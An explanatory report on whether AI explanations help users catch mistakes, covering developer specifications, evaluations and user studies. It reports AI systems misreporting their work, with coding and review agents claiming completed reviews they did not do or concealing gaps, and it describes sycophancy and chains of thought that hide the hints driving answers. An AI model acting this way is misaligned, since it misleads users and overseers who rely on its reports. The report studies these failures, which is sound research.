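| Disagreement | Don't change a factual answer to match the user's opinion | Give an honest assessment even if it is unwelcome |
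| The user's judgment | Briefly point out a possible problem, then respect the user's decision | Encourage independent thinking and let users reach their own conclusions |

Anthropic treats the last of these as part of honesty. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more capable and influential. Google's 2025 guidelines for the Gemini app were much shorter and dealt mainly with harmful content.

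OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to requiring checkable explanations in two examples. In one, a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. The good reply estimates about 100 and lists the assumptions behind the figure, while the same estimate without an explanation counts as a violation. In the other, a model gets a hard geometry problem wrong but names an assumption it isn't sure about. OpenAI classes this as a minor issue and a confident wrong solution as a violation. The reader can test the named assumption, like the claim about posts and gaps in the second fence explanation.

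The general rules are less helpful. OpenAI ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, the farmer would be better off with no answer than with £96 and a doubt about the end posts, even though testing that doubt would lead to the right answer. The ranking doesn't distinguish a vague "I might be wrong" from a doubt about the step that is wrong. OpenAI does say the assistant can put a qualifier near the uncertain part of a response, but doesn't require it.

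OpenAI also asks assistants to state their assumptions, though its examples mostly concern what the user meant. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for the city in New York and mention that the user may have meant a different Rochester. This works well because the user knows which city they meant. Users often find it harder to judge an assumption the assistant makes in its reasoning, and the assistant may not notice that it has made one.

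OpenAI's Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering difficult problems that required calculation. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), this made up for the limitations of earlier models, and current ones learn to do it through reinforcement learning. The advice was meant to help the model get the answer right, so the model can do this work in a hidden chain of thought that no user reads.

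Anthropic's constitution says that because Claude works so quickly, it may need to take active steps to let people oversee its work. Pointing out the weakest step in an explanation would be one way to do this, but the constitution doesn't make it a rule for everyday explanations.

An assistant that makes an honest mistake in counting the fence posts therefore breaks the Model Spec's rule against reasoning errors, but it doesn't necessarily break either document's honesty rules.

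### What the developers test

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' actual behavior. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely the models follow it. They wrote 596 short prompts covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%.

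The improvement since GPT-4o is large, but some of it comes from rules that OpenAI wrote after training the older models. The gap between the two newest "Thinking" models could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking graded its own replies, which may have raised its score. There were fewer than three prompts for each part of the document, so the scores are weak evidence about any one rule, such as the one on stating assumptions.

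Developers also publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, included tests for invented facts and sycophancy. On the sycophancy test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145. Anthropic says it will use its system cards, among other places, to be open about where Claude departs from the constitution. A set of online notes, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, describes an Anthropic evaluation called Constitutional Adherence. One of its seven themes is honesty, which includes calibration.

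These tests all score what the model writes. None measures how many errors readers find when given an explanation. OpenAI could run such a test, since Kirchner et al. and McAleese et al. did so in their research there. It would cost more than having a model grade replies, and the developer would need to collect wrong answers from each new model. A few hundred would be enough for a rough comparison with the previous model.

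Published documents can also overlook important causes of bad behavior. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of xAI, whose August 2025 risk framework did not describe safeguards against unauthorized changes to the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok. Such a change had led Grok to make antisemitic comments the month before. Similarly, a test of the model alone could miss how the product affects users' ability to find errors, because one app might show reasoning that another hides.

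### What appears on the screen

Depending on the product and its settings, a user may see the raw reasoning (as with DeepSeek), a summary of it, links to sources, or only the finished answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, introduced in March 2026, can also show a plan before it finishes, so that the user can redirect it partway through. This should help when the model has misunderstood the request, but it is less likely to reveal a mistake in carrying out the plan, as the six-format experiment suggested.

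Several other updates made answers quicker or smoother. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two of its settings because users preferred faster responses. In March, it reported that GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the update directly reflected user feedback. In May, it made GPT-5.5 Instant's responses easier to read, with fewer that were long or heavy on bullet points.

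Removing caveats that appeared on every answer may do no harm, and Park and colleagues' findings about tone suggest that less declarative phrasing could even make people more careful. But a doubt about a particular step can also look like an interruption, especially to a user who assumes the answer is right. OpenAI doesn't report in its notes whether useful doubts disappeared along with the useless ones.

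### How often people question an answer

Experiments can show whether people find errors when asked to look, but developers' records of conversations give a better idea of whether people look in ordinary use. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, using a model to detect behavior such as questioning Claude's reasoning or pointing out missing context. In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. These users were 5.6 times as likely as the others to question Claude's reasoning.

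Users were less critical when Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. This fits the idea that polish discourages checking, but people may ask for finished products in different situations. They can also check an app by running it, which leaves no trace in the conversation.

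All such data have the same limitation, because someone who looks up a claim in another window and finds that it is correct has no reason to tell Claude. The sample also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out people who read one answer and stopped. Nobody established which of Claude's answers were wrong, so the figures can't show whether people questioned those answers. Anthropic could learn more by taking conversations in which experts had already found a mistake and counting how often the user had objected to it.

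### The pull towards agreement

A developer that trains its assistant on users' ratings may teach it to please users. OpenAI found this out after it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead. The Model Spec's existing rule against sycophancy hadn't been enough to prevent the problem.

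This was mainly a failure of tone and judgment, and it doesn't show that the update made errors in explanations harder to find. The quick withdrawal also shows that the public can push back against obvious flattery. Users would be much less likely to complain about a mistake hidden by a smooth explanation, because they wouldn't know about it.

Research suggests that many people prefer responses that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed people's choices between pairs of responses and found that whether a response matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people chose it. People also sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed a misconception to one that corrected it.

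In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied AI advice about personal conflicts. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, advice from a sycophantic model left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Personal conflicts have no verifiable right answer, so this is only indirect evidence about how people would rate an assistant that pointed out a mistake in a calculation.

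*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for cases in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, with roughly one conversation in 1,300 at risk of seriously distorting the user's beliefs. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Ratings were lower than usual when users seemed to have acted on advice that didn't reflect their own values, but stayed high when they seemed to have acted on false beliefs, presumably because they had not discovered the error.

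OpenAI has committed to optimizing responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out some of the worst incentives, but not optimizing for thumbs-up ratings. Because a thumbs-up often does indicate benefit, it is hard to avoid also rewarding responses that users like but that don't help them.

### Customers who pay for mistakes

Commercial pressure could also favor checkable explanations where the customer bears the cost of an error. Suppose a law firm asks an assistant 100 questions and gets five wrong answers. Each unnoticed mistake costs the firm £2,000, and staff time costs £1 a minute. If more checkable explanations each take three extra minutes to read but together help staff catch two more mistakes, the firm spends £300 and saves £4,000. Someone with 100 household questions, where a mistake costs £20, would do five hours of extra reading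 to save £40, and might reasonably prefer shorter answers.

Developers already sell some products designed to let professionals check the assistant's answers. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI introduced healthcare configurations for software developers in November 2026, some of which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return cited findings. A citation lets a doctor check a finding against its source, but it helps only if the doctor opens it, and it doesn't reveal a mistake in how the assistant applied the finding to a patient.

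The person who chooses the product may not be the one who checks its answers. A hospital manager might value the time an assistant saves, while its doctors have to find the errors and take the blame for any they miss. Buyers also can't easily compare how well products help users find errors. They can look up a model's accuracy on a medical exam, but the tests described above don't show how many of its mistakes a doctor would catch. A large hospital could measure this itself before signing a contract by giving its doctors a set of the assistant's right and wrong answers, but a small clinic would probably have to rely on what the seller tells it.

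## What can an explanation do when the user cannot check the work from it?

Users may be unable to check an answer from its explanation because the explanation leaves out what led to the answer, or because the work is too long or too hard to follow. They then have to take the answer on trust, much like a small clinic that has to rely on a seller's word. In mathematics and software, a program can sometimes check the work, but the user still has to make sure that it checked the right thing.

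### Reasons the explanation leaves out

Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to unfaithful explanations in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Hase and Potts (2026) write in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that the models in that study interpreted the evidence in a prompt selectively to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined.

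In April 2025, Anthropic published a similar test of two models that reason before they answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A. When a hint influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude's chain of thought 25% of the time and in DeepSeek's 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

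In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the model has to choose which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint.

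These rates may not hold in other settings. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model. The measured rate can also depend on the judge, since judges can disagree about whether the same text relies on a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an answer that it then accepts for the reasons it gives.

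When an explanation omits something that influenced the model's answer, the omission does little harm if the reader can test the argument itself. It matters more if the reader has to rely on how the model weighed the evidence. For example, an assistant may recommend one of two job applicants and cite her experience as the reason. Everything it writes about her experience may be true even if the recommendation depended on something else, so checking those statements won't reveal the omission.

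### Predicting what a model will do

Such hidden reasons may show up when the model faces a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model read short descriptions, made judgments such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five models then predicted each tested model's answer to a case that differed in one or two facts, with and without the explanation.

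If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the gain is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

which is the net share of wrong predictions that the explanation corrects. A rise from 80% to 85% would be a gain of 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained real information about how the models decide.

However, much of that information didn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers used explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Most of the benefit seems to come from a good argument for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

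Some explanations were badly misleading. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. A user who had accepted the stated principle would have expected it to drive straight on again.

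People may also get less from explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions from its answers to related ones. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, a difference that may be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. They always predicted first without the explanation and then with it, so some of the extra confidence may have come from having a second look.

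### Training a model to mention what influenced it

Hase and Potts trained models to give more faithful reasoning. They added a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to each question and had the model answer with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning the first model gave with the cue and predicted its answer without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to make clear whether the cue had influenced its answer. Training then favored reasoning that led the simulator to the right prediction.

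On one set of logic questions, the simulator went from detecting 12% of influenced answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. But the method barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. When the researchers replaced the cues with ordinary variations on a question, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points.

In one example, a user says she ate the last donut after her husband said he would have it for breakfast, and adds that she doesn't think it was a big deal. Before training, the model notes her opinion in its reasoning and agrees with her, but doesn't admit that the opinion influenced its answer. After training, it reasons that most people would find the act unacceptable, then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still gives her the answer she wanted because Hase and Potts trained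 it to reveal the influence rather than resist it.

When an answer depends on judgment, an explanation should say what influenced the answer and what the answer would otherwise have been. The user can test this by asking again in a new session without giving an opinion. But the readers in these experiments were models, and they read the chain of thought, which most products hide. It is not yet known whether people would make better decisions with such explanations.

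### Reasoning that people misread

Even faithful reasoning may not help if people can't follow it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 graduates the raw reasoning of two models on grade-school math problems. They asked which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on, meaning which one, if removed, would have led the model to write something different in the later sentence's place. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither a technical background nor familiarity with AI made a significant difference.

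This experiment shows that people are poor at reconstructing how a model produced its text, but it doesn't show that they can't find mistakes in it. In one question, the later sentence gives the length of a sprint as 60 metres, and one of the earlier sentences gives the same length. But the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because deleting that sentence changed what the model wrote next. A reader who picks the sentence with the length has misjudged what influenced the model, but can still check the length against the problem.

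Raw reasoning is also tiring to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's reasoning harder to follow than summaries of it, although models learned more from the raw version. This result and the finding that weaker models can follow reasoning that tires people both suggest that developers need to write separately for human readers. In *ReTrace*, Felder and Miller (2025) found that interactive visual layouts helped people understand a model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort than raw text did. They measured comprehension but not how many errors people caught.

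### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can check a model's code without following its reasoning, because they can read or run the code. They still miss many mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six small Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the tests provided. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functionality.

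Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. Advanced programmers fixed it in 57% of their tasks, intermediate programmers in 39% and beginners in 17%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three programs performed. Practice may explain some of this, but finding a mistake in a program you were confident about is also a good reason to check the next one. The effect of a visible failure may be short-lived. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

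Ordinary code review may be no more thorough. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The median request received no comments on specific lines, whether a person or an AI agent had written it. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to criticize, so the lack of comments doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed.

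An agent could help by explaining what the tests leave out. Suppose it writes a program to calculate library fines and reports that all the tests pass. This tells the librarian very little. It could add:

> The tests do not include holidays. I count a holiday as a late day, so a book due on 24 December and returned on 27 December is charged for three days.

A librarian who knows that the library doesn't charge for Christmas Day can find the mistake without reading any code. As with the earlier 200-step solution, the reader needs a good place to look, and here the check takes only a few seconds. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't vary what the agent told people, so their experiment can't show how much such a note would help.

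### Reports of work that never happened

An agent may work for hours, then send the user a short report. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but its code discarded every instruction meant for the database. The user can't find this kind of failure by checking whether the report makes sense.

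In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents falsely report completing a review. They planted defects in collections of files, including software code and mathematical proofs, and asked agents based on 12 models to review the files. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

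By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed in its final report that the review was complete or did not mention the gap. Agents opened more files when they were required to delegate some work to other agents. But when those reviews were still incomplete, agents did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reports, depending on the model.

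| Review and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file opened | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the report disclosed it | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the report did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but the report claimed a complete review | 58.2% |

Agents missed the most defects in the reviews where they honestly reported the gap, partly because many of these were reviews of the proofs, where defects were hard to find. But the missed defects also made the disclosure useful, since users could see from it that they needed to look further. In the other reviews combined, agents missed about 45% of the planted defects and gave no such warning.

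Smyth and colleagues made the reviews demanding because smaller, simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) used small collections of code and one-line instructions. Each of its 14 agent setups made 12 attempts, and most never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut. False reports therefore seem more likely when the work is long and tedious, which is also when users are least able to check it.

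A report can also mislead even when all its numbers are real. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test in which research agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. When researchers removed its effect, little of the claimed improvement remained.

For this sort of work, software should produce part of the explanation directly from the agent's activity log. Smyth and colleagues identified the unopened files without relying on a model's judgment, so a product could show users the same list. It could also show the tests the agent ran, their results, and every experiment, including the unsuccessful ones. The model could then explain why it skipped certain files and what problems they might contain. But users can't tell from a log how well the agent understood what it read, and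 agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the defects.

### A proof that a machine has checked

Some work doesn't need a human reader to find its errors. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that computer scientists had used to argue that many problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions. There are $2^n$ possible choices. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant $\delta > 0$ such that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in fewer than about $2^{\delta n}$ steps.

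In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports that the refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. Nobody needs to read such a proof to check for faulty steps, and it doesn't matter whether the model faithfully explains how it found the proof.

People still wanted a proof they could understand, and researchers posted simpler ones within days. A simpler proof can help readers see why a result is true and use its ideas elsewhere. It can also help confirm that the formal theorem means what people think it means, which Lean can't check.

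### Whether it is the right theorem

To state the refutation formally, someone has to define what an algorithm is and decide what counts as one step. If a single step could multiply numbers of any length, some hard problems would become easy for reasons that don't apply to real computers. A proof based on that definition could be valid without answering the original question.

The farmer's fence has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an assistant defines the number of posts as the length of the fence divided by the spacing, then proves that the posts for a 60-metre fence cost £96. Lean would accept the proof, because the conclusion follows from the definition. The farmer needs to hear that, by this definition, a 10-metre fence with posts every 5 metres has two posts. He can see that this is wrong without knowing Lean.

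A reader may also think a correct theorem means more than it does. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't settle whether P equals NP, and it may not provide a practical way to solve large problems. For example, an algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps for $n$ variables would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would need $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, steps.

The limits of a guarantee matter even more when people rely on it for security. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One set of proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error when they run in a single thread on inputs up to a set size.

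This guarantee is valuable, but a company can't assume it applies if its product uses several threads or accepts larger inputs. A program without memory errors can also still give wrong results. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for instance, took 20 person-years. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, many more people will have to decide whether a proof covers what they need.

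Asking another model to review the code may not reveal a missing requirement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments on Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude caught all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. When the right behavior depended on specialist knowledge, AI reviewers without a written specification caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the function and the model. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known points, and in all five reviews the model raised a different issue and declared the code correct.

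An explanation of machine-checked work should therefore focus on what the proof establishes and can leave out most of the proof. It should state the guarantee in ordinary language beside the formal version, along with any definitions and assumptions that a user might not expect. It should also give an example just outside the guarantee, such as an input slightly too large for the RISC-V proofs. The model may make a mistake in the ordinary-language version, so small examples that someone can test are especially useful.
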